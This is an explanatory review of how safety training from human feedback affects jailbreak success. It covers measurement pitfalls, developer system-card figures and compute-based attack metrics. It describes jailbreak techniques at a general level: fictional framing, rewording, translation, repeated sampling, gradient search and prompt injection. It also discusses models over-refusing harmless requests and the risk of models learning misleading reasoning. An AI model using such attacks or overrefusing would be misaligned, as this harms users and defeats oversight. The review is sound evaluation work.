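# How far safety training from human feedback protects language models against new jailbreaks, and what retraining costs

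## How safety training from human feedback works and how attack success is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This gives the model its knowledge but doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably, so developers then add safety training, which is any further training of the model itself to decline harmful requests. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to withhold, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story.

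Any claim that RLHF cut jailbreaks by a given amount depends on the training method and on how jailbreaks were counted, and published work is often vague about one or the other.

### Training from preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a good example because its developers published so much detail. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

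The pairs serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which appears in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

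Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts: equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

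$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the pairs. The target is noisy to begin with. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time.

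In the last step no person rates anything. The model answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
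- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over those prompts and the answers the model currently gives.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ fixed from the step before.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT model.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part.
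- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from the starting model.

The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token training, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on several public benchmarks.

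The average runs only over prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. How the model treats a prompt unlike any of them is a matter of generalisation, and the objective contains nothing that controls it. The penalty has a consequence too, visible in the exact optimum that Rafailov and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its old probability times a positive factor. If a refusal outscores a harmful answer by $5\beta$, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal fall by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and stay above zero. Practical training only approximates this optimum, so the formula is no measurement of any real model. It does make it less surprising when a model that refuses once complies on the fortieth try.

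The objective does not include safety, either. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful, and prioritized harmlessness only in the final evaluation. RLHF becomes safety training when people compare answers by how harmful they are. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected such comparisons at Anthropic for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had 324 crowdworkers try to make an assistant misbehave and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two answers. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the resulting harmlessness score reflects a rather small group's idea of harm.

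### Methods that RLHF results often mix in

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, because Bradley–Terry needs only a difference of scores, and an ordinary classification loss remains:

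$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w-s_l\big)\big],\qquad s_k=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. An answer's implied reward is high when the model being trained is much more likely to produce it than the starting model was.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) may still use feedback from people, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning, so a result from a DPO model is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

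*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaces human labels for harm with AI feedback. A model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers under about ten written principles, and is then trained on the rewrites with SFT. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles to produce the harm labels. Humans still label helpfulness, so the reward combines human and AI labels. AI feedback is attractive because RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI ranking as much cheaper, with similar or better benchmark results.

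Rule-based rewards go a step further and skip the comparisons for safety. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" and had a language model estimate the probability that each one holds. The total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i f_i(x,y)$$

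with $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ the score of a reward model for helpfulness alone, $f_i$ the features built from those probabilities and $w_i$ their fitted weights. On an F1 score that combines safety with usefulness, the rule-based model reached 97.1 and a human-feedback model 91.7. A model with helpfulness training only reached 95.8, above the human-feedback one. The rule-based and human-feedback models were comparably safe, but the human-feedback model refused many more harmless requests (over-refusal).

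The term "RLHF" gives little information about how some recent reasoning models are trained for safety. In deliberative alignment, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A model then learns to imitate both. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that combines SFT on written policies with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity.

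A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them, without changing the language model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one filter for inputs and one for outputs, both trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a newer design that checks the answer together with the request. Alongside RLHF, Ganguli and colleagues tested rejection sampling, which generates 16 answers and keeps the two with the best harmlessness scores. It uses the same preference model as RLHF but leaves the language model unchanged. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot from outside faces whatever combination of defenses the developer uses and usually cannot tell which one caused a refusal.

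### What an attack success rate counts

The standard measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR). In the version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out, a tester takes $n$ harmful requests and allows up to $K$ answers to each:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1 \text{ for some } t\le K\,\big]$$

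Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds. The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because this kind of rate is the share of goals reached, and one goal may have taken hundreds of attacks. Other studies use ASR to mean the share of individual attempts that succeed.

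Measured attack success depends first on how the request is worded. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a request that the model would normally refuse, so the plain request is the natural baseline. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, complied with 24% of plain requests and 100% after persuasive rewording. For Llama 2-7B, the figures were 0% and 22%. Part of the gap arises because the rewording test gave the attack extra chances, keeping the best of five tries.

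Also, some requests labeled "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through a published set of 160 and found questions about how to use dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of that set without a jailbreak, which does little to show that they are dangerous.

Measured attack success also depends on the attacker. A fixed list of known prompts measures resistance only to that list, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's answers and can revise their prompts accordingly from attackers who have its parameters and can optimise against them directly. Testing with live attackers has overturned at least one conclusion from fixed tests. Anthropic's earlier fixed tests had shown that a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was an effective safety measure. When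 Ganguli and colleagues tested the same kind of model with live attackers, it was not significantly harder to break than a plain one.

### Attempts, percentages and effort

Suppose a single attempt on one request succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 39% after fifty, and 63% ($1-0.99^{100}$) after a hundred. The chance rises only because the attacker repeats the same attack.

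The calculation holds for one request with a fixed $p$, but averages over many requests behave differently. If half the requests in a test never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average per attempt is still 1%, but the ASR after a hundred attempts is about 43% and can never pass 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses measurements in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, which is slower than the exponential fall for any single request. Extrapolating from a 1% average to 63% can therefore overstate the risk for the whole set while understating it for the requests most likely to succeed.

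Repeating a request also works well in practice. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers, the strictest of three automated judges counted success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model by repeating plain requests 50 times with randomness set much higher. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model, also with roughly 50 tries but with a slightly different judge. These figures show a weakness in how attack success is measured, but they provide little evidence about current models because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

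Unequal numbers of attempts have also produced false rankings. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a method that only varies sampling settings and 31% for a gradient-based search. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from the best of 392 answers and the 31% from a single answer. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%, but Nguyen and colleagues reversed that ranking when they allowed both attacks at most five answers and limited the rewriting to one search. The fictional scenario then succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting 16%.

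The measured benefit of safety training also depends on how the reduction is expressed and how many attempts the attacker gets. If training cuts the success rate per attempt from 4% to 1%, the rate falls by 3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 75%. A cut from 40% to 10% is also a 75% reduction, but a fall of 30 points. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at one request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98% at the 4% rate and 63% at the 1% rate, a relative reduction of only about 36%.

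Because repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, some researchers measure the effort needed to succeed. Some measure the computation an attack uses before it finds a working prompt. Others count hours of expert work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers took 100 hours to find the only universal jailbreak (one technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests) against the newer filter. Others estimate the cost in dollars of one working jailbreak.

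### Who decides that an attack worked

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use software to judge them. The crudest method searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used it on attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, and got an attack success rate of 96.0% across three models. When a language model graded the answers with a scoring guide for how specific and convincing they were, the same attacks scored 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers checked, the model had only translated the request back into English.

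Better judges exist. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the independent researcher Mu (2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, matched the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset and wrongly called a failure a success 5.8% of the time. The weakest had a precision of 64.7% on the harder dataset, so people rejected about one in three of the attacks it counted as successes. However, each dataset came from the developers of one of the judges.

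A false-alarm rate near 5% sounds harmless until attacks become rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one attempt per request as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. Take a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If retraining halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate goes from 6.7% to about 5.9%, and most of the improvement disappears into the judge's mistakes.

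The error rates depend on how harm is defined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest used a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging software.

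The same team then ran eight judges on identical answers from two models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One author labelled 1,040 answers to a gradient-based attack as a human reference. All eight judges agreed on 928 of them, nearly all plain failures. The other 112 answers contained 39 of the 48 that the human label counted as successes, so the judges parted company exactly where it mattered. Five of the eight, against the human labels:

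| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The human labels show no real difference in safety between the two models, but a paper that used only the HarmBench classifier could report Llama 3 as safer, and one that used only OpenAI's moderation tool could report it as less safe. Wan and colleagues found that the classifier's misses were mostly fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool wrongly flagged refusals, many of them to requests about bombs or weapons. The cutoff on a scale also affects the ASR. When one judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting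 scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, against 1.3% for scores of 5 alone.

Every judge scored a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, 58 to 91 points higher than the first. Wide gaps can therefore remain when the judge changes, although the translation result shows that they do not always. The human reference is one person's reading of English requests from a single dataset, so the table is better evidence that the judges disagree than of which judge is right.

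### Whether a successful answer is useful

Wan and colleagues distinguish between a model complying with an instruction and its output having harmful consequences. A model may agree to write fake news but produce an obvious joke, or agree to explain a weapon but give a recipe for sauce. Only three of the 76 papers they reviewed measured any kind of utility.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier judges badly overstated attack success compared with human readers, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. One attack reduced accuracy by up to 91%, and an attack's success rate showed no apparent relation to how much it reduced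 the model's usefulness.

Jailbreaking degrades performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% of benchmark performance for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

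## What developers report before and after safety training

Developers publish most of the before-and-after figures on safety training, because usually only they have both versions of a model. Few of those figures measure jailbreaks, and fewer still isolate the effect of the training. The figures that come closest are among the oldest, from the Anthropic study whose crowdworkers supplied the harm comparisons described above.

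### Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study

Ganguli and colleagues built models in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and made four versions of each. The first was a plain language model given one example conversation to make it behave like an assistant. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third added rejection sampling to the second, and the fourth added RLHF to the second. The researchers assigned crowdworkers to versions at random and didn't tell them which version they were attacking. After each conversation, usually one to four turns long, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

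The RLHF model began as the prompted model of the same size, so comparing the two shows the model before and after RLHF. The comparison measures the combined effect of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the reward covered both.

The attackers were motivated amateurs. Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Paying by the task rewarded speed, and some workers reused one template for insults, changing only the target. The researchers didn't know whether workers who asked about bombs or drugs could tell if the answers would work. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although their training data included Python programs.

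The study's best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. This holds for only one of the two main measures, the harmlessness score, which comes from the preference model. RLHF had trained the model to maximise that score, so a good score is partly built in, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The workers' own ratings are more independent evidence, and they showed no clear trend with size for any version.

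Workers reported success in about 35% of the 38,961 attacks. That figure isn't the failure rate of an RLHF model, because only 7,871 of the attacks were on RLHF versions. Plain or prompted models received 27,109 (70%). The 52-billion-parameter prompted model alone received 17,739 of those, because its conversations supplied the data for the preference model.

Rejection sampling was the hardest version to break by the workers' ratings, but RLHF matched it on the harmlessness score at the largest model size. The preference model used in both methods therefore worked at least as well for choosing among finished answers as it did for training. Rejection sampling requires a lot of computation each time the model is used, while RLHF moves that computation to training. The researchers also thought that rejection sampling often stayed harmless by being evasive.

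The ratings are not very reliable. Three reviewers reread 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Their agreement with the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 on a simple success-or-failure rating.

Even the better-protected versions produced many harmful answers. A few Anthropic staff, testing informally, also found that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character if asked. This type of attack was missing from the published data, which contained nearly 39,000 attempts by crowdworkers, so the size of a test is a poor guide to how much of the problem it covers.

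### Early results from other models

OpenAI tested InstructGPT for toxic language, which is different from testing its resistance to attack. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but had no advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's, which is unsurprising for a model trained to follow instructions. RLHF without labels for harm can therefore make a model easier to misuse.

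*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the RLHF models that Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked. The team had people choose between answers from different models and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the model's answer about 64% of the time. These scores rank models but don't measure how often attacks succeed, and a model can win most harmlessness comparisons and still produce harmful answers under persistent attack. The team also found that a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to be useful, a problem that recurs throughout this literature. Ganguli and colleagues explain that this is why the preference model was trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

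Meta came closer to measuring an attacker's effort. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues had more than 350 people attack successive versions of the chat model and counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a rule-breaking answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, about 90% of the prompts that had worked on one version failed on the next.

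Several kinds of training changed between those versions, so the fall isn't an effect of RLHF alone. The 90% figure covers attacks Meta already knew about. An hourly count of newly written prompts would also miss most repeated attempts with the same prompt, which worked well on this same small model in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI discussed separately as a remaining problem. It is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show what share of these requests GPT-4 still answered.

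The 82% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-4 was a more capable model than GPT-3.5 from the start and OpenAI had added rule-based rewards to its safety training. Comparing GPT-4 before and after that training would have been more informative. OpenAI had both versions, and its system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) printed answers from an early version beside answers from the launched one. But OpenAI chose which examples to print, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

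### Deliberative alignment

In ordinary RLHF, people label answers using a written safety policy, and the model learns the rules only indirectly, from their labels. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) instead taught OpenAI's o-series reasoning models the text of the policy.

The method has two stages. In the first, developers fine-tune the model to imitate the policy-guided reasoning and answers described earlier. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the examples, and the developers keep only the good ones. They remove the policy from the requests before fine-tuning, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a judge model with access to the policy considers compliant. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning directly might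 teach the model to write misleading reasoning. No person has to write or rank answers for the safety part, so the human feedback is now mostly in the written policy.

OpenAI gave early results for o1-preview in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). On StrongREJECT, a test built by Souly and colleagues, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. The metric, goodness@0.1, measures how safe a model's answers are under the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on each request, so it is much harsher than an average over all techniques. On a separate set of difficult jailbreaks and borderline cases, 93.4% of o1-preview's answers were safe, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's.

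These are large gains against jailbreaks. But o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in its ability to reason at length as well as in its safety training, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy. They also don't measure how the model would do against an attacker who adapts, because StrongREJECT uses a fixed list of known techniques.

### The 2026 system cards

The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two tests, both run with the production safety classifiers off. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including OpenAI's automated red-teamer GPT-Red, wrote the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The score is the share of attacks that the model refuses.

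In the second test, automated attackers read the model's answers and adapt their approach over several turns. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI held these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

In a separate post on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer that wasn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques.

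The same system card reports some higher percentages for a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Astra's resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The user is usually the victim of such an attack, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released under two names, with stricter filters on Fable. Anthropic tested the model with those filters off, sending it plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. It ran the tests once on the model alone and once with the system prompt from its consumer chat product, which gives the model standing instructions.

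| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, model alone | The same, with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, model alone | The same, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

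The newest model in the table has the worst score on harmful requests when it runs alone, with unsafe answers to 5.33% of them, against 2.91% for Mythos 5. It also had the fewest unnecessary refusals. Anthropic traces most of the gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details meant to reduce harm. The grading was deliberately strict about such answers. Still, safety training doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next.

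Adding a page-long system prompt cut Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a 91% reduction without retraining. That was a bigger difference than changing the model made. Attributing the gap between a chat product and a bare model to RLHF would therefore greatly overstate the effect of RLHF.

The table measures responses to direct requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's multi-turn tests come closer to measuring that. Policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, an older Claude model plays that user, and the tested model has to behave well for the whole conversation. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 passed in 60% of conversations without the system prompt and 94% with it. Mythos 5 scored 54% without the system prompt, but with margins of 14 points on both models, the difference is too small to show which did better. Reviewers also found the new model somewhat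 easier to sway with framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise.

Anthropic did its main cybersecurity jailbreak testing with the classifiers on. Its automated attacker, a Claude-style assistant without safety training, could call the protected model 400 times, learned when a classifier had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checked whether the attack achieved its goal in a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Because the classifiers were on, the result doesn't show how much the model's training contributed.

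Press coverage can obscure that distinction. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that Fable 5 now blocked, in over 99% of cases, the one jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier did the blocking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so the figures in the table describe the previous version.

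Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats model training and safeguards applied while the model runs as separate measures, and it reports jailbreak results under cybersecurity and under chemical and biological harm. In November, the press reported 99.5% "jailbreak resistance" for Gemini 4 Argon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gave the figure alongside the launch of ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test for robotics systems. A percentage like this means little without details of the attacks, the number of attempts and the state of the filters, so it shouldn't be ranked against OpenAI's 91.5%.

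### How far to trust these comparisons

A developer's choice of test prompts can strongly affect the result, even if the developer doesn't mean to favor the new model. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally robust, and each fails on its own random 10% of possible attacks. If a tester collects only prompts that broke the older model, the older model will resist 0% of them and the newer one will resist 90%.

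OpenAI's fixed test has a milder form of this problem, since its attackers were trying to break earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are expected for this reason. Holding out an attacker tests whether Astra merely memorised its training attacks, but it doesn't remove this bias. If OpenAI assembled its cybersecurity set in the same way, some of the rise from 59% to 91.5% comes from how the attacks were selected. The adaptive test is better evidence because its attacker adapts to whichever model is being tested.

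The reported improvement can also depend on which version of the older model is used for comparison. OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 include three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, tested on difficult requests about violent wrongdoing. The original gave safe answers 91.3% of the time, the May update 95.9% and the June update 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.9%, which is 4.6 points above the original and 0.8 points below the June update. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets all change.

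Attributing an improvement to one kind of training is harder still. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data mix, the grading during reinforcement learning and the training against jailbreaks. Astra is also more capable. People who use Astra benefit from the improvement, but comparing the two models doesn't show how much each change contributed, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of RLHF.

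Developers also help decide what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker announced one shortly after the model's launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes can be reasonable, since much of what people post as a jailbreak is harmless, but the company has an interest in the answer. Ganguli and colleagues, writing as Anthropic researchers, said that most organisations that attack their own models have strong reasons not to share what they find. When outsiders run common tests, such as those in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the developer at least doesn't choose the prompts.

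These reports are still useful. Anthropic published a table in which its newest model came last, which suggests that system cards are not only advertising. Developers can also run experiments that nobody else can without their help. They can switch off the classifiers, which ordinary customers can't do, and they keep intermediate versions of the model. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and it gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Running the same attacks on models with and without this training would measure the effect of safety training directly, much as the 2022 study did. The 2026 comparisons described here use older finished models instead.

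Developers also know which attacks went into training. Outsiders who test a model with an attack that seems new can't be sure, whether it succeeds or fails, that training didn't include it or something very similar. OpenAI's tests with held-out attackers address this problem, but their value depends on how much those attackers differ from the ones used in training, and readers have only OpenAI's description of the difference.

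## Controlled comparisons of training stages

Comparing versions of one base model that differ only in their later training is a cleaner experiment than comparing finished models. A base model is the network after pretraining alone. Outsiders can run this experiment on open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Most of these models are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and few went through RLHF in the strict sense, so the results are better evidence about safety training in general than about human feedback.

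### Measuring an attack by the computing it uses

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran three attacks on ten open models and counted how much computing each success took:

- Template attacks wrap the request in a ready-made disguise, picked at random from eight for each attempt.
- In iterative rewriting, a second language model reads the target's answer and rewords the request.
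- Gradient-based search uses the target's own parameters to find a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely when it follows the request.

An attack gets at most ten steps per request and stops at its first success. The unit of cost is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ of them to process $L$ tokens, so one step of a template attack costs

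$$c = 2N_M L_{\mathrm{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

where the first term is the target model writing its answer and the second is the judge model reading it. Rewriting adds a pass through the rewriting model. Gradient-based search is far more expensive because each step tries out 128 candidate strings.

Let $s_i$ be the step at which trial $i$ first succeeds, counted as infinite if it never does. For $n$ trials, the risk after $k$ steps and the average computing spent by then are

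$$R(k)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\le k\}}{n},\qquad C(k)=\sum_{t=1}^{k} c(t)\,\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge t\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts the trials that meet the condition and $c(t)$ is the cost of step $t$, which only trials still running at that step have to pay. Plotting $R$ against $C$ gives the risk-compute curve. The main summary number is the computing at which the curve reaches 50% risk:

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_k\{C(k): R(k)\ge 0.5\}$$

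Suppose each attempt costs 10 units, and an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests at the first attempt and on 20 more at the second. All 100 requests need a first attempt but only 70 need a second, so the average cost is 10 + 7 = 17 units per request. Risk is now 50%, so $C_{@0.5}$ is 17. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the paper records the cost as infinite.

This measure distinguishes a model that is jailbroken on the first attempt from one that is jailbroken only on the tenth, which ASR after ten attempts does not. But larger models score better almost automatically, because each attack step against them takes more computing. Gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computing against the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version, but the larger model also has about 15 times as many parameters.

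The absolute figures also look wrong. With the paper's typical token counts, its formula gives about 36 teraFLOPs (trillions of operations) for one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model, including 32 for the judge. Yet the paper reports reaching 50% risk on such a model with 9.2 teraFLOPs, less than one attempt would use. Comparisons between model versions of the same size should still be valid, because an error like this would affect all the versions similarly.

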